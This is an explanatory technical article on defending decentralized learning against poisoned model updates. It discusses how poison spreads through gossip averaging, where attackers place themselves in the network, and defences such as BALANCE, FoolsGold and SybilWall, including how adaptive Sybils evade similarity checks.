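# Gossip-based detection of poisoned updates in decentralized learning

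## Decentralized training and what a node cannot see

Decentralized learning trains a machine-learning model across many computers, or nodes, without a central server. Each node keeps its own data, trains a copy of the model on it and exchanges the result with a few neighbours. Many papers call this decentralized federated learning, after the older method of federated learning. In that method, every node sends its model to one server, which returns the average. The server is a bottleneck, and training stops if it fails. But it helps security because it can compare all the updates in a round and look for unusual ones, while a node in a decentralized network receives only what its neighbours send.

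Attackers can exploit this narrow view by sending poisoned updates, which are model updates made to damage the trained model or plant a chosen error in it. A node that mixes a poisoned update into its own model passes part of the damage on. In gossip-based detection, nodes share records, test results or proofs about other nodes, so that a receiver can judge an update with evidence it could not have gathered itself.

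### One round of training

Picture the network as a graph, with a link wherever two nodes exchange models. Two nodes that share a link are direct neighbours; any other two are distant nodes to each other. Training runs in rounds of three steps, in the scheme that Biswas, Boutet and colleagues (2026), in *Your Neighbors Know*, follow. Node $i$ first improves its model by gradient descent on its own data, which turns its parameters $\theta_i^{t}$ into $\theta_i^{t+1/2}$. It then sends the result to its neighbours and receives theirs. Last, it replaces its model with a weighted average:

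$$\theta_i^{t+1}=\sum_j W_{ij}\,\theta_j^{t+1/2}$$

The matrix $W$ holds the weights. $W_{ij}$ is zero when no link joins nodes $i$ and $j$, and each row sums to 1. A common rule gives the link between $i$ and $j$ the weight $1/(1+\max(d_i,d_j))$, where $d_i$ is the number of neighbours of $i$. The rest of row $i$ goes to node $i$'s own model. *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning* (Gabrielli and Tolomei, 2026) uses this rule.

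Take three nodes in a line, A–B–C. B has two neighbours and the others have one, so both links get a weight of 1/3:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2/3&1/3&0\\1/3&1/3&1/3\\0&1/3&2/3\end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose the model is a single number and local training leaves A at 3, B at 6 and C at 12. A then computes (2/3)·3 + (1/3)·6 = 4. B takes the plain mean of all three and gets 7, and C gets 10. The network mean stays at 7. A second averaging with no training in between would give 5, 7 and 9, and repeated averaging would bring all three nodes to 7. In real training, local updates between averagings pull each node's copy back towards its own data. C never receives anything from A, yet after the second averaging A's original 3 has a weight of 1/9 in C's model, because B had already mixed it in.

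Much of the literature calls this averaging step "gossip". *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip* (He, Karimireddy and Jaggi, 2022) uses the word for exactly the weighted sum above. *Data Poisoning Attacks in Gossip Learning* (Pham, Potop-Butucaru and colleagues, 2024) describes attacks on "gossip learning", which is also model averaging: each node periodically sends its model to a neighbour, which merges it with its own. In evidence gossip, by contrast, nodes pass on information about other nodes so that receivers can judge updates. The clearest case is SybilWall, a defence from *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (Werthenbach and Pouwelse, 2023), in which nodes relay records of other nodes' models. A receiver compares such a record with the models its neighbours send but never averages it into its own.

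"Gossip" is also a networking term. Syros, Yar and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning*, deliver model updates over GossipSub, a protocol for publishing messages to subscribers. GossipSub is used there to transport updates, and it would carry evidence just as well.

### Ways to poison an update

In data poisoning, the attacker alters the training examples and then trains as usual. In model poisoning, the attacker changes the training procedure or the parameters themselves, for instance by scaling up an update to increase its influence.

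Some attackers only want the model to fail, whatever the input, while others want it to make a particular error. The simplest way to cause a particular error is label flipping, in which the attacker swaps the labels of two classes in its data so that the model learns to confuse them. A backdoor is stealthier because the model gives the attacker's chosen label to inputs that carry a trigger pattern and treats all other inputs normally. Pham and colleagues, for example, stamped a nine-pixel pattern on 20% of an attacker's images of handwritten digits and relabelled those images as 0. The usual measure of such an attack is its success rate, the share of test inputs for which the model gives the wrong answer the attacker intended. Accuracy on clean inputs can stay high throughout, so a node that monitors only its accuracy may not detect the attack.

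One attacker can also pose as many participants by running several false identities, called Sybils. A link between a Sybil and an honest node is called an attack edge. Sybils are easy to create in an open network, where nobody checks identities, and they let the attacker send the same poisoned update into the network at many points at once.

What makes all of this hard to detect is that honest updates differ too. Researchers speak of non-IID data (short for "not independent and identically distributed") when the distribution of data varies from node to node. One hospital sees mostly fractures and another mostly burns, and their models drift apart with no malice involved. Experimenters imitate this by dealing out the classes unevenly. In the default image experiments of Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning*, 80% of a node's data come from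 one class. ("Byzantine" is the field's word for a participant that may deviate from the protocol in any way it likes.)

### How poison reaches distant nodes

Suppose an attacker adds a fixed deviation $\alpha u$ to its model each round before sending it, where $u$ is a direction and $\alpha$ a size. Gabrielli and Tolomei compare the poisoned run with a clean one and follow only the part of the difference that averaging moves around. After $T$ rounds it is

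$$\hat\Delta^{(T)}=\alpha\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(W^{t}\,\mathbf 1_{\mathcal B}\right)u$$

where $\mathbf 1_{\mathcal B}$ marks the attacker's nodes with a 1 and all others with a 0. The powers of $W$ do the work here. Entry $(i,k)$ of $W^t$ is the weight with which a contribution from node $k$ reaches node $i$ after exactly $t$ averagings, added up over every path of that length. Since the attacker injects afresh each round, the powers add up.

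Suppose A is the attacker in the three-node line and adds 27 each round. B's model is off by 9 after the first round, 18 after the second and 27 after the third, while C's is off by 0, 3 and 8. Everything that reaches C comes through B, which has followed the protocol.

In the second round, C receives a model from B that is off by 9. It would receive the same model if A were honest and B had added the 9 itself, so C cannot tell which of them poisoned it. C cannot undo the mixing, because it has neither A's model nor the average from which B started training. Werthenbach and Pouwelse conclude more generally that no node can work out what another node's own training contributed in a round.

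The formula leaves out that honest training wears a planted error down. Pan and Tang (2026), in *Beyond Passive Aggregation*, add this effect, borrowing from models of epidemics. In their version the strength $s$ of the poison at each node follows

$$s(t+1)=(I-\Lambda)\,W\,s(t)+\mathbf u$$

where $\mathbf u$ is the fresh injection and $\Lambda$ holds a decay rate $\lambda$ for each honest node. Poison moves one link per round. For a node at distance $d$ from the source, they bound its strength by the injection times $(1-\lambda)^{d}\sum_{k=0}^{t-d}(1-\lambda)^k$, so it weakens geometrically with distance and builds up over time towards a ceiling. With a decay of 10% per round and one unit injected at A, the line would settle at about 5.1 units in B and 3.9 in C. The constant decay is a simplification that Pan and Tang adopt to keep the mathematics tractable; in a deep network the true process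 is not linear.

Biswas and colleagues trained an image classifier on 16 nodes, each with three neighbours. One node was an attacker trying to plant a backdoor, and the others had no defence. The average attack success rate among honest nodes passed 50% within 80 rounds. It rose first among the attacker's direct neighbours, to above 80%, and later among the other honest nodes, to about 60%. Rejecting three quarters of the malicious updates only reduced the average to 34%. When the attacker stopped poisoning at round 100, the success rate fell by just 30 percentage points over the next 80 rounds, and it rebounded quickly once the poisoning resumed.

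In a network of sixteen nodes, no node is far from the attacker. On a ring, Gabrielli and Tolomei saw a backdoor survive for only some hops from its source. Honest nodes can also relay attacks other than backdoors. In *On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning*, Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso (2022) describe an attack in which the adversary sends a victim's own updates back to it, and the attacker's honest neighbours pass the malicious update on and amplify its effect.

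### Why the attacker's position matters

Because poisoned updates travel along links, an attacker who can choose which nodes to take over can do more damage by picking well-connected ones. He et al. argue that the threat depends on how much averaging weight honest nodes give the attackers, not on the attackers' share of the whole network. Syros et al. found that 5% of the nodes are enough for a successful backdoor when the attacker picks well-connected ones. Pham et al. compared taking over the highest-degree nodes with taking over random ones, using 45 attackers among 150 nodes. Targeting the hubs changed the backdoor result by an average of 48 percentage points in a network with a few dominant hubs, but by only 1 point in a small-world network, where most nodes have similar numbers of links.

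Number of links is a crude guide, however, since two hubs may reach the same nodes. Gabrielli and Tolomei therefore score a whole set of attackers $\mathcal B$ at once. Their Byzantine Placement Influence is the sum of powers from before, averaged over the set $\mathcal H$ of honest nodes:

$$\Phi_T(W,\mathcal B)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal H|}\,\mathbf 1_{\mathcal H}^{\top}\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T}W^{t}\Big)\mathbf 1_{\mathcal B}$$

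For the three-node line over three rounds, an attacker at the end scores 0.65 and an attacker in the middle scores 1. The score depends only on the graph and the number of rounds, so computing it requires no training. To find a strong set of nodes, the attacker repeatedly adds the node that raises the score most, and can then swap single nodes in and out until no swap raises the score further.

Gabrielli and Tolomei tried this with 50 nodes, 5 of them attackers, over 30 rounds on handwritten digits. They used six kinds of graph with similar numbers of links but very different shapes. Honest nodes averaged without a defence. The table gives the backdoor's average success rate among honest nodes, in per cent.

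| Graph | Random nodes | Most-linked nodes | Highest influence (with swaps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring of ten fully linked groups | 38.6 | 37.0 | 44.0 |
| Ten groups with more links between them ("dragonfly") | 41.4 | 39.1 | 45.3 |
| Scale-free, with a few hubs | 19.7 | 49.6 | 59.5 |
| Five loose communities | 27.2 | 56.0 | 64.7 |
| Dense core, sparse periphery | 17.0 | 50.4 | 60.6 |
| Random points linked when close | 32.3 | 29.3 | 48.9 |

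The gain is small on graphs where all positions are much alike and large where some have an advantage. Picking the most-linked nodes works on graphs with hubs but does no better than chance on the others. The influence score worked on all six graphs, although a rival method that spreads attackers far apart did slightly better on the dragonfly graph, at 46.0%. With five runs per entry, the uncertainty is considerable. For the scale-free result, it is about ten points either way, compared with a gap of 40 points.

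In these experiments, every node had similar data and the attacker knew the whole graph. Assuming this much knowledge is generous to the attacker but reasonable for a test, because a defence tried only against badly placed attackers may have succeeded by luck.

### A filter that looks only at its own neighbourhood

BALANCE, the defence of Fang and colleagues, shows how far a node can get by itself. Each node treats its own freshly trained model as the standard. It accepts a neighbour's model only if the distance between the two is small enough:

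$$\|\theta_i-\theta_j\|\le\gamma\,e^{-\kappa t/T}\,\|\theta_i\|$$

Here $\|\cdot\|$ is the Euclidean length of a vector, $\gamma$ sets the initial tolerance, and $\kappa$ sets how fast it tightens as round $t$ approaches the last round $T$. With the default settings $\gamma=0.3$ and $\kappa=1$, the tolerance shrinks from 30% of the length of the node's own model to 11%. The check needs no extra messages. The node averages the models it accepts and mixes that average with its own model, which gets weight $\alpha$ (0.5 by default).

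In the original tests, 4 of 20 nodes were attackers and each node was linked to ten others. With this method, even the worst-off honest node misread no more than 11% of handwritten digits under any of seven attacks, and a backdoor succeeded 1% of the time. Plain averaging led to error rates of about 90% under six of the seven. When each node had data from only three classes, the method's error rate rose to at most 14%. The tolerance is hard to set. Fang and colleagues found that nodes reject honest neighbours if it shrinks too fast and may admit malicious ones if it is too wide. Non-IID data narrow the range of workable tolerances because they make honest models differ more.

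Gabrielli and Tolomei then ran a backdoor attack against BALANCE on two 20-node graphs from the BALANCE evaluation, first with the 4 attackers in their original positions and then with 4 attackers in high-influence positions. The change raised average backdoor success among honest nodes from 39.2% to 99.8% on the random graph and from 16.0% to 82.4% on the ring. In some cases BALANCE did worse than plain averaging, perhaps because filtering gives more relative weight to the malicious models that pass the filter.

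These numbers come from settings much looser than the defaults, with $\gamma=1.5$, $\kappa=0.5$, and a weight of 0.75 on the neighbours' models. For the first four fifths of training, a node with that tolerance would accept a model whose parameters were all zero. The experiment is therefore good evidence that position can decide whether a local filter appears to work, but not that BALANCE would fail as badly with its default tolerance.

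### Three facts hidden from a single node

BALANCE compares a node's own model with the one it has just received, but some of the most revealing information about a neighbour is in neither model. A tighter threshold would not remove this limit.

A node cannot tell whether a neighbour's model matches one sent elsewhere in the network. Sybils that share a poisoned dataset tend to produce very similar models, and an honest node linked to two of them can notice the resemblance. As Werthenbach and Pouwelse point out, an attacker can prevent this by spreading the attack edges so that each honest node is linked to at most one Sybil. To make the comparison, the node would then need a record of what distant nodes have sent. SybilWall relays such records, as running sums of each node's models, and scores them for similarity.

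A node also does not know what its neighbours sent to others. Fang and colleagues and He and colleagues both allow an attacker to send a different model along each link, which is known as equivocation. This helps the attacker against a distance rule, because it receives its neighbours' models anyway and can tailor each model it sends to the node that will check it. Werthenbach and Pouwelse exclude equivocation by assumption, requiring every node to broadcast one model to all its neighbours. To detect equivocation, receivers have to compare what they received. Two conflicting messages for the same round, both signed by the sender, would prove it. Biswas and colleagues suggest a lighter check, in which receivers exchange hashes (short fingerprints) of the models they received, and a mismatch reveals that the sender sent them different models.

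Finally, a node that finds an update suspicious cannot see whether other nodes do too. An honest neighbour whose data come mostly from one class will send models biased towards that class, which can look just like a backdoor. When Biswas and colleagues had each node rely only on its own backdoor test, the nodes rejected over 80% of all updates under the most uneven data. A node therefore needs the test results of the suspect's other neighbours, who have examined the same model with different data. ARGUS, the defence that Biswas and colleagues built, collects these results.

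Distance alone does not make any of this evidence trustworthy. An argument from He et al. applies here. Two groups of honest nodes, each fully connected internally, are joined by a single link, and one attacker is linked to both groups. Every node holds a 0 or a 1, and the goal is for the honest nodes to agree on the average of their values. In the first case, both groups hold 0, and the attacker pretends to connect the first group to another group that holds 1 but is otherwise identical to the second. In the second case, the first group still holds 0, but the second group holds 1 and the attacker's invented group holds 0. Nodes in the first group receive the same information in both cases, with one neighbouring group appearing to hold 0 and the other 1, but the true average is 0 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. Any answer they agree on must therefore be wrong by at least 0.25 in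 one of the two cases.

Relaying evidence alone does not break the tie, since an attacker who can invent a group of nodes can also invent their records and test results. Signatures help only if receivers know which identities are real. He et al. note that this would require every node to have a unique identifier known to all the others, which they consider impossible on general communication graphs.

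## Recognizing coordinated attackers by the similarity of their models

SybilWall takes its rule for acting on relayed records from FoolsGold, a defence for federated learning that Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh introduced in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018). Sybils with a shared goal send similar updates, so in FoolsGold the server gives less weight to clients whose updates are too similar.

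Fung and colleagues first showed how much more effective an attacker becomes with a second identity. Ten honest clients each held images of a different handwritten digit, and an attacker held images of 1s labelled as 7s. With one attacking client, the trained model classified 35.9% of 1s as 7s. With two, the figure rose to 96.2%, because the attackers outweighed the only honest client with correctly labelled 1s. Discarding outliers does not prevent this, since an attacker with enough Sybils turns the honest clients into the outliers. The similarity test does not require an estimate of the number of attackers, and extra Sybils only produce more matches for it to detect.

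### From histories to weights

The server keeps a history for each client, the sum of all updates the client has sent. An update $\Delta_i^t$ is the difference between the model that client $i$ returns in round $t$ and the model the server gave it. Clients train on small random batches, so even two Sybils with the same goal can send quite different updates in a single round. Over many rounds, the random parts tend to cancel, leaving the common direction.

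The server then compares every pair of histories $H_i$ and $H_j$ by cosine similarity:

$$c_{ij}=\frac{H_i\cdot H_j}{\|H_i\|\,\|H_j\|}$$

The cosine similarity of two update histories is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. It does not depend on their lengths, which matters because a Sybil can easily scale its updates, whereas changing their direction makes the attack less effective.

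Let $m_i$ be client $i$'s highest similarity to any other client. An honest client that holds data from the attacked class may look somewhat like the Sybils and so have a high $m_i$. FoolsGold therefore includes a correction that Fung and colleagues call pardoning. Wherever $m_j$ is greater than $m_i$, the server multiplies the similarity $c_{ij}$ by $m_i/m_j$. Suppose an honest client is most similar to a Sybil, at 0.5, and that Sybil is most similar to another Sybil, at 0.99. The correction cuts the honest client's 0.5 to about 0.25 but leaves the similarity between the two Sybils at 0.99.

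Each client's score is one minus its highest corrected similarity:

$$a_i=1-\max_{j\ne i}c_{ij}$$

A single close match is enough to give a client a low score. The server then divides all the scores by the largest, so at least one client gets a 1. This rescaling protects honest clients whose models are all fairly similar, but it relies on at least one client being honest. If all were Sybils, the least similar one would get full weight. SybilWall has the same problem, so Werthenbach and Pouwelse assume that every node has at least one honest neighbour.

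The logit step pushes the rescaled scores towards the two extremes:

$$a_i\leftarrow\ln\frac{a_i}{1-a_i}+0.5$$

The server sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. In effect, a score under about 0.38 becomes 0 and a score over about 0.62 becomes 1. Without this step, 990 Sybils with a score of 0.01 each would together have as much weight as 9.9 fully trusted clients.

Finally, Fung and colleagues multiply each update by its score and add the results to the shared model. Werthenbach and Pouwelse describe this step as a weighted average of the trained models, where each model's weight is its score divided by the sum of all scores.

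Fung and colleagues tested three of these steps by removing them one at a time. Without histories, five Sybils with very noisy updates succeeded in their attack. Without pardoning, an attack on a network-intrusion classifier still failed, but errors on the attacked class rose because the server had penalized honest clients. Without the logit step, 990 Sybils overwhelmed ten honest clients. By default, though, their experiments compared only the current round's updates, so the empirical evidence for using histories comes largely from one test.

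### SybilWall's version of the rule

In SybilWall, every node does this calculation itself. It leaves its own model out of the comparison, because an attacker cannot reach the node's own data or training, and adds the model back at the end with a weight of 1. Neighbours are therefore not penalized for having models similar to the node's own.

The larger change is that the comparison now includes records of distant nodes, which arrive through a random relay, as well as those of direct neighbours. The node still averages only its direct neighbours' models with its own.

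For example, suppose each history has three numbers, and a node has two honest neighbours with histories (1, 0.2, 0) and (0.2, 1, 0) and one Sybil neighbour with history (0, 0, 1). The honest neighbours have a similarity of 0.4/1.04, or about 0.38, so each scores 0.62. The Sybil has a similarity of 0 to both, so it scores 1.

A relayed record then arrives from a second Sybil elsewhere in the network, with history (0, 0.1, 1). The similarity between this history and the first Sybil's is about 0.995, so the first Sybil's score falls to about 0.005. The honest neighbours' scores stay at 0.62, and rescaling raises them to 1.

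| Neighbour | Score without the record | Weight after all steps | Score with the record | Weight after all steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First honest | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.62 | 1 |
| Second honest | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.62 | 1 |
| Sybil | 1 | 1 | 0.005 | 0 |

Before the record arrives, the Sybil looks like the node's most trustworthy neighbour and contributes about a quarter of the node's next model, but afterwards its contribution falls to zero.

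The same mechanism can also penalize an honest neighbour. If the second Sybil's record is replaced with one from an honest distant node whose data resemble the first neighbour's, say (1, 0.3, 0), the first neighbour's score drops to about 0.004 and the node excludes it, while the Sybil keeps its full weight. Pardoning does not help, because the two honest nodes are each other's closest match and the ratio between their highest similarities is 1. Each additional record increases the chance that an honest neighbour will closely resemble another node.

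In other designs, similarity counts in a model's favor. In *Chisme* (2025), a method for decentralized learning on uneven data, a node uses cosine similarity to guess which other nodes have data like its own, and it gives their models more weight. Similarity shows only that two nodes learned from similar data or pursued similar goals. It is evidence of an attack only if honest nodes are rarely that similar.

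### Why SybilWall compares models and not updates

A server in federated learning can compute each update exactly because it supplied the client's starting model. In a decentralized network, receivers don't have the sender's starting model, so they cannot compute the update exactly. *Chisme* similarly argues that existing methods that compare parameter changes are unsuitable for gossip learning because they need a common baseline or synchronized exchanges.

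The sender could report its starting model too, but receivers could not check the report. A Sybil could invent a starting model to make its update appear to point in any direction. Werthenbach and Pouwelse consider two ways to verify the starting model and reject both. If nodes shared their training data, others could repeat the calculation, but keeping those data private is a main purpose of decentralized learning. Nodes could also average their models repeatedly before each round of training until they all held the same one, but this works only if every node takes part honestly.

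SybilWall therefore uses model histories, the running sums of the models themselves. A receiver can compare these without having to trust the sender about which model it started from. This gives a weaker signal, because most of a trained model comes from the node's neighbours and only a small part from its own latest training.

Repeated averaging gives all the models something in common, which can lower the weights of honest nodes more than those of attackers. Adding a fourth number, 3, to every history in the example represents this shared part. The similarity between the honest neighbours then rises from 0.38 to 0.94, and their similarity to the Sybil rises from 0 to 0.90. With no relayed record, each honest neighbour's final weight drops from 0.97 to 0.34, while the Sybil keeps a weight of 1 and now supplies 37% of the average.

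If the second Sybil's record arrives with the same fourth number, the test still gives the honest neighbours a weight of 1 and the Sybil a weight of 0. This requires the common part to be the same for both Sybils. Werthenbach and Pouwelse assume that the attacker lacks the computing power to train a separate model for each Sybil, so all of them send the same one. An attacker with more power could start each Sybil from a different average, and their model histories would then diverge. This would affect update histories less, because they leave out the starting model. Records from different rounds add a further mismatch.

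If all nodes began with the same initial model, a partial remedy would be to subtract it from every model in a history, which a receiver could do without trusting the sender. *On the effects of similarity metrics in decentralized deep learning* (2024) compares nodes both by their weights and by how far those weights have moved from their initial values. Subtracting the initial model would remove the initial weights, but not what a node has since absorbed from its neighbours.

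### Whether Sybils really are more alike than honest nodes

The detection methods described so far depend on Sybils resembling each other more than honest nodes do. Fung and colleagues tested this by varying how the data were distributed. In a system with ten honest clients, five Sybils tried to make a model misclassify one class as another. In each group, the data ranged from a single class per client to an even mix of all classes. Across all 25 combinations, on handwritten digits and on faces, the attack succeeded in at most about 1% of cases. Even honest clients with evenly mixed data remained distinguishable, because random batches made their updates differ while the shared poison kept the Sybils' updates similar.

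These Sybils did not disguise their similarity. In *The Limitations of Federated Learning in Sybil Settings*, a later paper on FoolsGold, Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh distinguish "clones", which train on identical data, from "act-alikes", which train on different data, and "clowns", which make up their updates without any data. They present FoolsGold as a defence against clones.

*Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar, 2026) challenges the premise further. The researchers divided 546,028 hospital admissions among ten simulated hospitals, which trained a model to predict deaths in hospital. A central server combined the updates, and Sybils joined at round 10. The researchers measured AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above one who survived. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

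| Sybils' behaviour | Sybils' share of participants | AUC with FoolsGold |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0% | 0.889 |
| Identical updates | 60% | 0.888 |
| Training on real records with flipped labels | 50% | 0.892 |
| Adaptive: each Sybil varies its updates | 33% | 0.464 |

FoolsGold worked perfectly against identical Sybils. Their histories had a similarity of 1, so the server gave them no weight from the first round of the attack, even when they outnumbered the hospitals by 15 to 10. It was the only defence based on the content of updates that worked at every share of identical Sybils. FoolsGold could also recognize the Sybils with flipped labels, because they started from the same model and trained towards the same wrong goal.

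The adaptive Sybils reversed the result by varying their updates until the hospitals' updates were more alike than theirs. The hospitals' updates were similar because all the hospitals were learning from the same clinical patterns, so FoolsGold penalized them instead. Five Sybils' share of the total weight rose from about a third to all of it by round 26. When the Sybils varied their updates less, FoolsGold still worked, even against ten Sybils, with an AUC of 0.893. The outcome depends on whether the Sybils' updates are more or less alike than those of the honest nodes, and an attacker can control how alike the Sybils' updates are.

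More evidence would not have helped, because the server in this experiment already received every update in every round. A node that received every record in its network would have no more information than that. Relaying can help a node find matching Sybils that it would otherwise miss, but it doesn't help when the Sybils have made themselves different.

However, the experiment is a limited test of FoolsGold. The adaptive Sybils sent made-up updates that wrecked the whole model, whereas Fung and colleagues designed FoolsGold to counter attempts to plant a particular error. Sybils with flipped labels are closer to that kind of attack, but Tertulino and colleagues did not test adaptive versions of them. They also left out an optional part of FoolsGold that gives more weight to the parameters that most influence predictions.

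Fung and colleagues showed that sybils can make themselves look different by varying parameters that hardly affect the model's output, without weakening the attack. Such an attack on a model trained on handwritten digits succeeded when the server compared all parameters, but failed almost completely when it compared only the most influential tenth or fewer. When it compared only about a hundredth, honest clients also began to look like colluders and accuracy fell. Werthenbach and Pouwelse acknowledge that SybilWall is open to the same kind of disguise and leave the choice of parameters to future research.

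Sybils are harder to disguise when they have to differ in parameters that matter, because Sybils that push in different directions make less progress towards their goal. Fung and colleagues tested Sybils that withheld their poison whenever they had become too similar. In one setting, the attacker needed at least ten Sybils for every honest client whose data opposed the attack, whereas without a defence it would only have needed to outnumber those clients. Fung and colleagues accept that an attacker with enough Sybils can still win. SybilWall's threat model lets the attacker create as many Sybils as it likes, so requiring more of them is weak protection on its own.

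An experiment with SybilWall itself gives weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In *Mitigation of Sybil-based Poisoning Attacks in Permissionless Decentralized Learning*, Mosqueda González, Hasan and Brunie (2025) trained a spam filter for text messages on 100 nodes, 33 of them malicious. They argue that FoolsGold and SybilWall are ineffective when Sybils send independently generated models, and they report that SybilWall did not effectively counter poisoning in their tests. But no defence they tried, including their own, stopped label flipping by diverse Sybils. They suspect that similarity measures cannot detect label flipping when there are only two classes, or perhaps in text data generally. The paper does not describe the network graph or SybilWall's settings, so it is hard to tell how much of the failure comes from assuming that Sybils send similar models.

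### A single attacker leaves no match

An attacker with only one identity does not need to disguise its model, because there is no second model for a record to match. The attacker keeps the high score that the lone Sybil had in the worked example, however many records the node collects. In the tests by Fung and colleagues, FoolsGold did worst against a single attacker. On the network-intrusion data, it also penalized an honest client for supposedly colluding with the attacker.

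Fung and colleagues recommend combining FoolsGold with a defence that removes outliers. They paired it with Multi-Krum, which discards the updates farthest from the others, and attacked the system with five Sybils and a separate lone attacker at once. Only the combination stopped both attacks. Multi-Krum required the defender to know in advance that there would be one outlier to remove, and it does poorly on non-IID data, where an honest node with unusual data can be the outlier. Werthenbach and Pouwelse likewise conclude that SybilWall cannot stop a single attacker unless it is combined with another method.

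## Relaying model records by weighted random choice

A second Sybil's record can expose the first only if it reaches a node linked to the first. To spread records, SybilWall has each node send a stored record of some other node whenever it sends its own model to a neighbour during ordinary training. The node picks this record at random, favouring records that have not travelled far.

### What each node stores

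Each node keeps a local database with one entry for every other node it has heard of. Werthenbach and Pouwelse define an entry as a tuple $(p,h,r,d,f)$:

- $p$ is the node that the record describes.
- $h$ is that node's model history.
- $r$ is the training round that the history dates from.
- $d$ is the number of links the record has crossed.
- $f$ is the neighbour that supplied it.

A node adds a record if it has no entry for $p$, and it replaces an existing entry if the new record comes from a later round. Direct neighbours send a new history every round, so their entries stay current and at distance 1. A distant node's entry does not change until a newer copy happens to arrive.

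The distance depends on the route a record took, which may not be the shortest. If a record from round 40 crossed two links and one from round 45 crossed four, the newer record replaces the older and the entry's distance rises from 2 to 4. When the database grows large enough to slow the comparison, a node can drop outdated entries, though Werthenbach and Pouwelse give no age limit.

### One round of the relay

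In round $T$, node $i$ does the following:

1. It receives one message from each neighbour and stores the two records inside, the neighbour's own and a relayed one.
2. It scores its neighbours by similarity, using the whole database, and averages their models with its own.
3. It trains the result on its own data, adds the trained model to its own history and signs the new history.
4. For each neighbour $j$, it makes a filtered copy of the database without its own record, $j$'s record or any record that $j$ supplied.
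5. It gives each remaining record the weight $\lambda e^{-\lambda d}$ and draws one record, with probabilities proportional to the weights.
6. It sends $j$ its own signed history and the drawn record, whose distance it raises by 1.

In symbols, the filtered copy is

$$\mathcal H_i^{\,j}=\{(p,h,r,d,f)\in\mathcal H_i : p\notin\{i,j\},\ f\ne j\}$$

and the message from $i$ to $j$, carrying a record of some node $k$ from round $r$, is

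$$m_{i\to j}^{T}=\langle M_i^{T},\ M_k^{r},\ d_k+1\rangle,\qquad M_i^{T}=\langle h_i^{T},\,i,\,T,\,S_i(h_i^{T},T)\rangle$$

$S_i$ is node $i$'s signature, which stops relays from altering a history, for instance to make two honest nodes look alike. The signature covers the history and the round but not the distance, which changes at every link. A dishonest relay can therefore claim that a record has crossed only one link when it has crossed three. With the default $\lambda$ of 0.8, that gives the record about five times the weight it should have in the next node's draw.

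The filter avoids sending $j$ records it obviously has, but it doesn't catch those that $j$ received from another node. This matters most for the nearest records, because if node $k$ is a neighbour of both $i$ and $j$, then $j$ gets a fresh history from $k$ every round and doesn't need a copy from $i$. Werthenbach and Pouwelse tested SybilWall on random geometric graphs, in which nodes are placed at random points on a plane and linked if they are close. In a large graph of this kind, any other neighbour of $i$ has about a 59% chance of also being a neighbour of $j$. The figure is probably lower in their networks, because they removed random links until no node had more than eight neighbours, but a good share of the draws at distance 1 would still have given the receiver nothing new.

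### Recovering a model from two histories

The message leaves out the sender's current model, which the receiver needs for averaging. Since a history is a running sum, the receiver can recover the model by subtraction:

$$w_i^{T}=h_i^{T}-h_i^{T-1}$$

Suppose the model is a single number and the sender's first three models are 2, 5 and 4. Its histories are then 2, 7 and 11, and in the third round the receiver recovers the third model as 11 − 7 = 4. Each message therefore carries two model-sized objects instead of three.

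The subtraction also prevents a sender from offering a poisoned model for averaging and an unrelated, harmless-looking history for comparison, because its neighbours derive one from the other. But they can check only the rounds in which they were listening. A node that first hears from a sender in round 50 has to accept the first 49 rounds of the sum without checking them.

A node that misses rounds cannot immediately recover individual models by subtraction. If a receiver holds the round-3 history of 11, misses rounds 4 and 5, and then receives a history of 24 in round 6, the difference of 13 is the sum of three models. The receiver cannot separate them, so it has to skip that round's averaging. If the next history is 29, it recovers a model of 5 and can resume averaging. Werthenbach and Pouwelse therefore have a returning node skip one additional round. No node left or joined the network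 during their experiments, so they did not measure how well this works.

### How λ divides the draws

Take a node with eight neighbours that is about to send a message to one of them. The filter removes that neighbour's record and leaves seven at distance 1. Suppose the filtered database also has 20 records at distance 2 and 40 at distance 3. The factor $\lambda$ in front of the exponential cancels out when the node turns weights into probabilities, so with $\lambda=0.8$ the total to divide by is

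$$7e^{-0.8}+20e^{-1.6}+40e^{-2.4}\approx 3.15+4.04+3.63\approx 10.81$$

The three groups therefore receive about 29%, 37% and 34% of the draws. A single record at distance 1 has a chance of 0.449/10.81, or about 4.2%, of being drawn. At distance 2 the chance is 1.9%, and at distance 3 it is 0.8%.

Each further link divides a record's chance by $e^{0.8}$, or about 2.2, but there are more records further away. Between distances 1 and 2 their number nearly triples, which more than makes up for the penalty. Between distances 2 and 3 it only doubles, so the group's share falls a little. Other values of $\lambda$ shift the balance considerably:

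| λ | All records at distance 1 | All at distance 2 | All at distance 3 | One record at distance 1 | One record at distance 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 14% | 33% | 53% | 2.0% | 1.3% |
| 0.8 | 29% | 37% | 34% | 4.2% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 67% | 26% | 7% | 9.6% | 0.2% |

As $\lambda$ approaches zero, each record's chance of being drawn approaches 1 in 67, and about 60% of the draws go to records at distance 3. At $\lambda=2$, two thirds of the draws go to the seven nearest records, which are the ones the receiver is most likely to have already.

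The effect of $\lambda$ depends on the network. In a large network spread over a plane, the number of nodes at distance $d$ grows roughly in proportion to $d$. With $\lambda=0.8$, about three quarters of the draws would then go to records from within three links, if every record had arrived by its shortest route. In a network with many long-distance links, the number of nodes may triple with each extra link, while the weight of a record falls only by a factor of 2.2. The nodes at each distance then get a larger share of the draws than those one link closer. Werthenbach and Pouwelse kept $\lambda$ at 0.8 and used only geometric graphs, so their experiments do not show whether 0.8 is a good choice, or whether a weighted draw works better than an even one.

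### Whether poison fades before it does harm

Werthenbach and Pouwelse justify the preference for nearby records by arguing that honest training weakens poison with distance. They rely on this effect to contain sparse attacks, in which attack edges are few and far apart.

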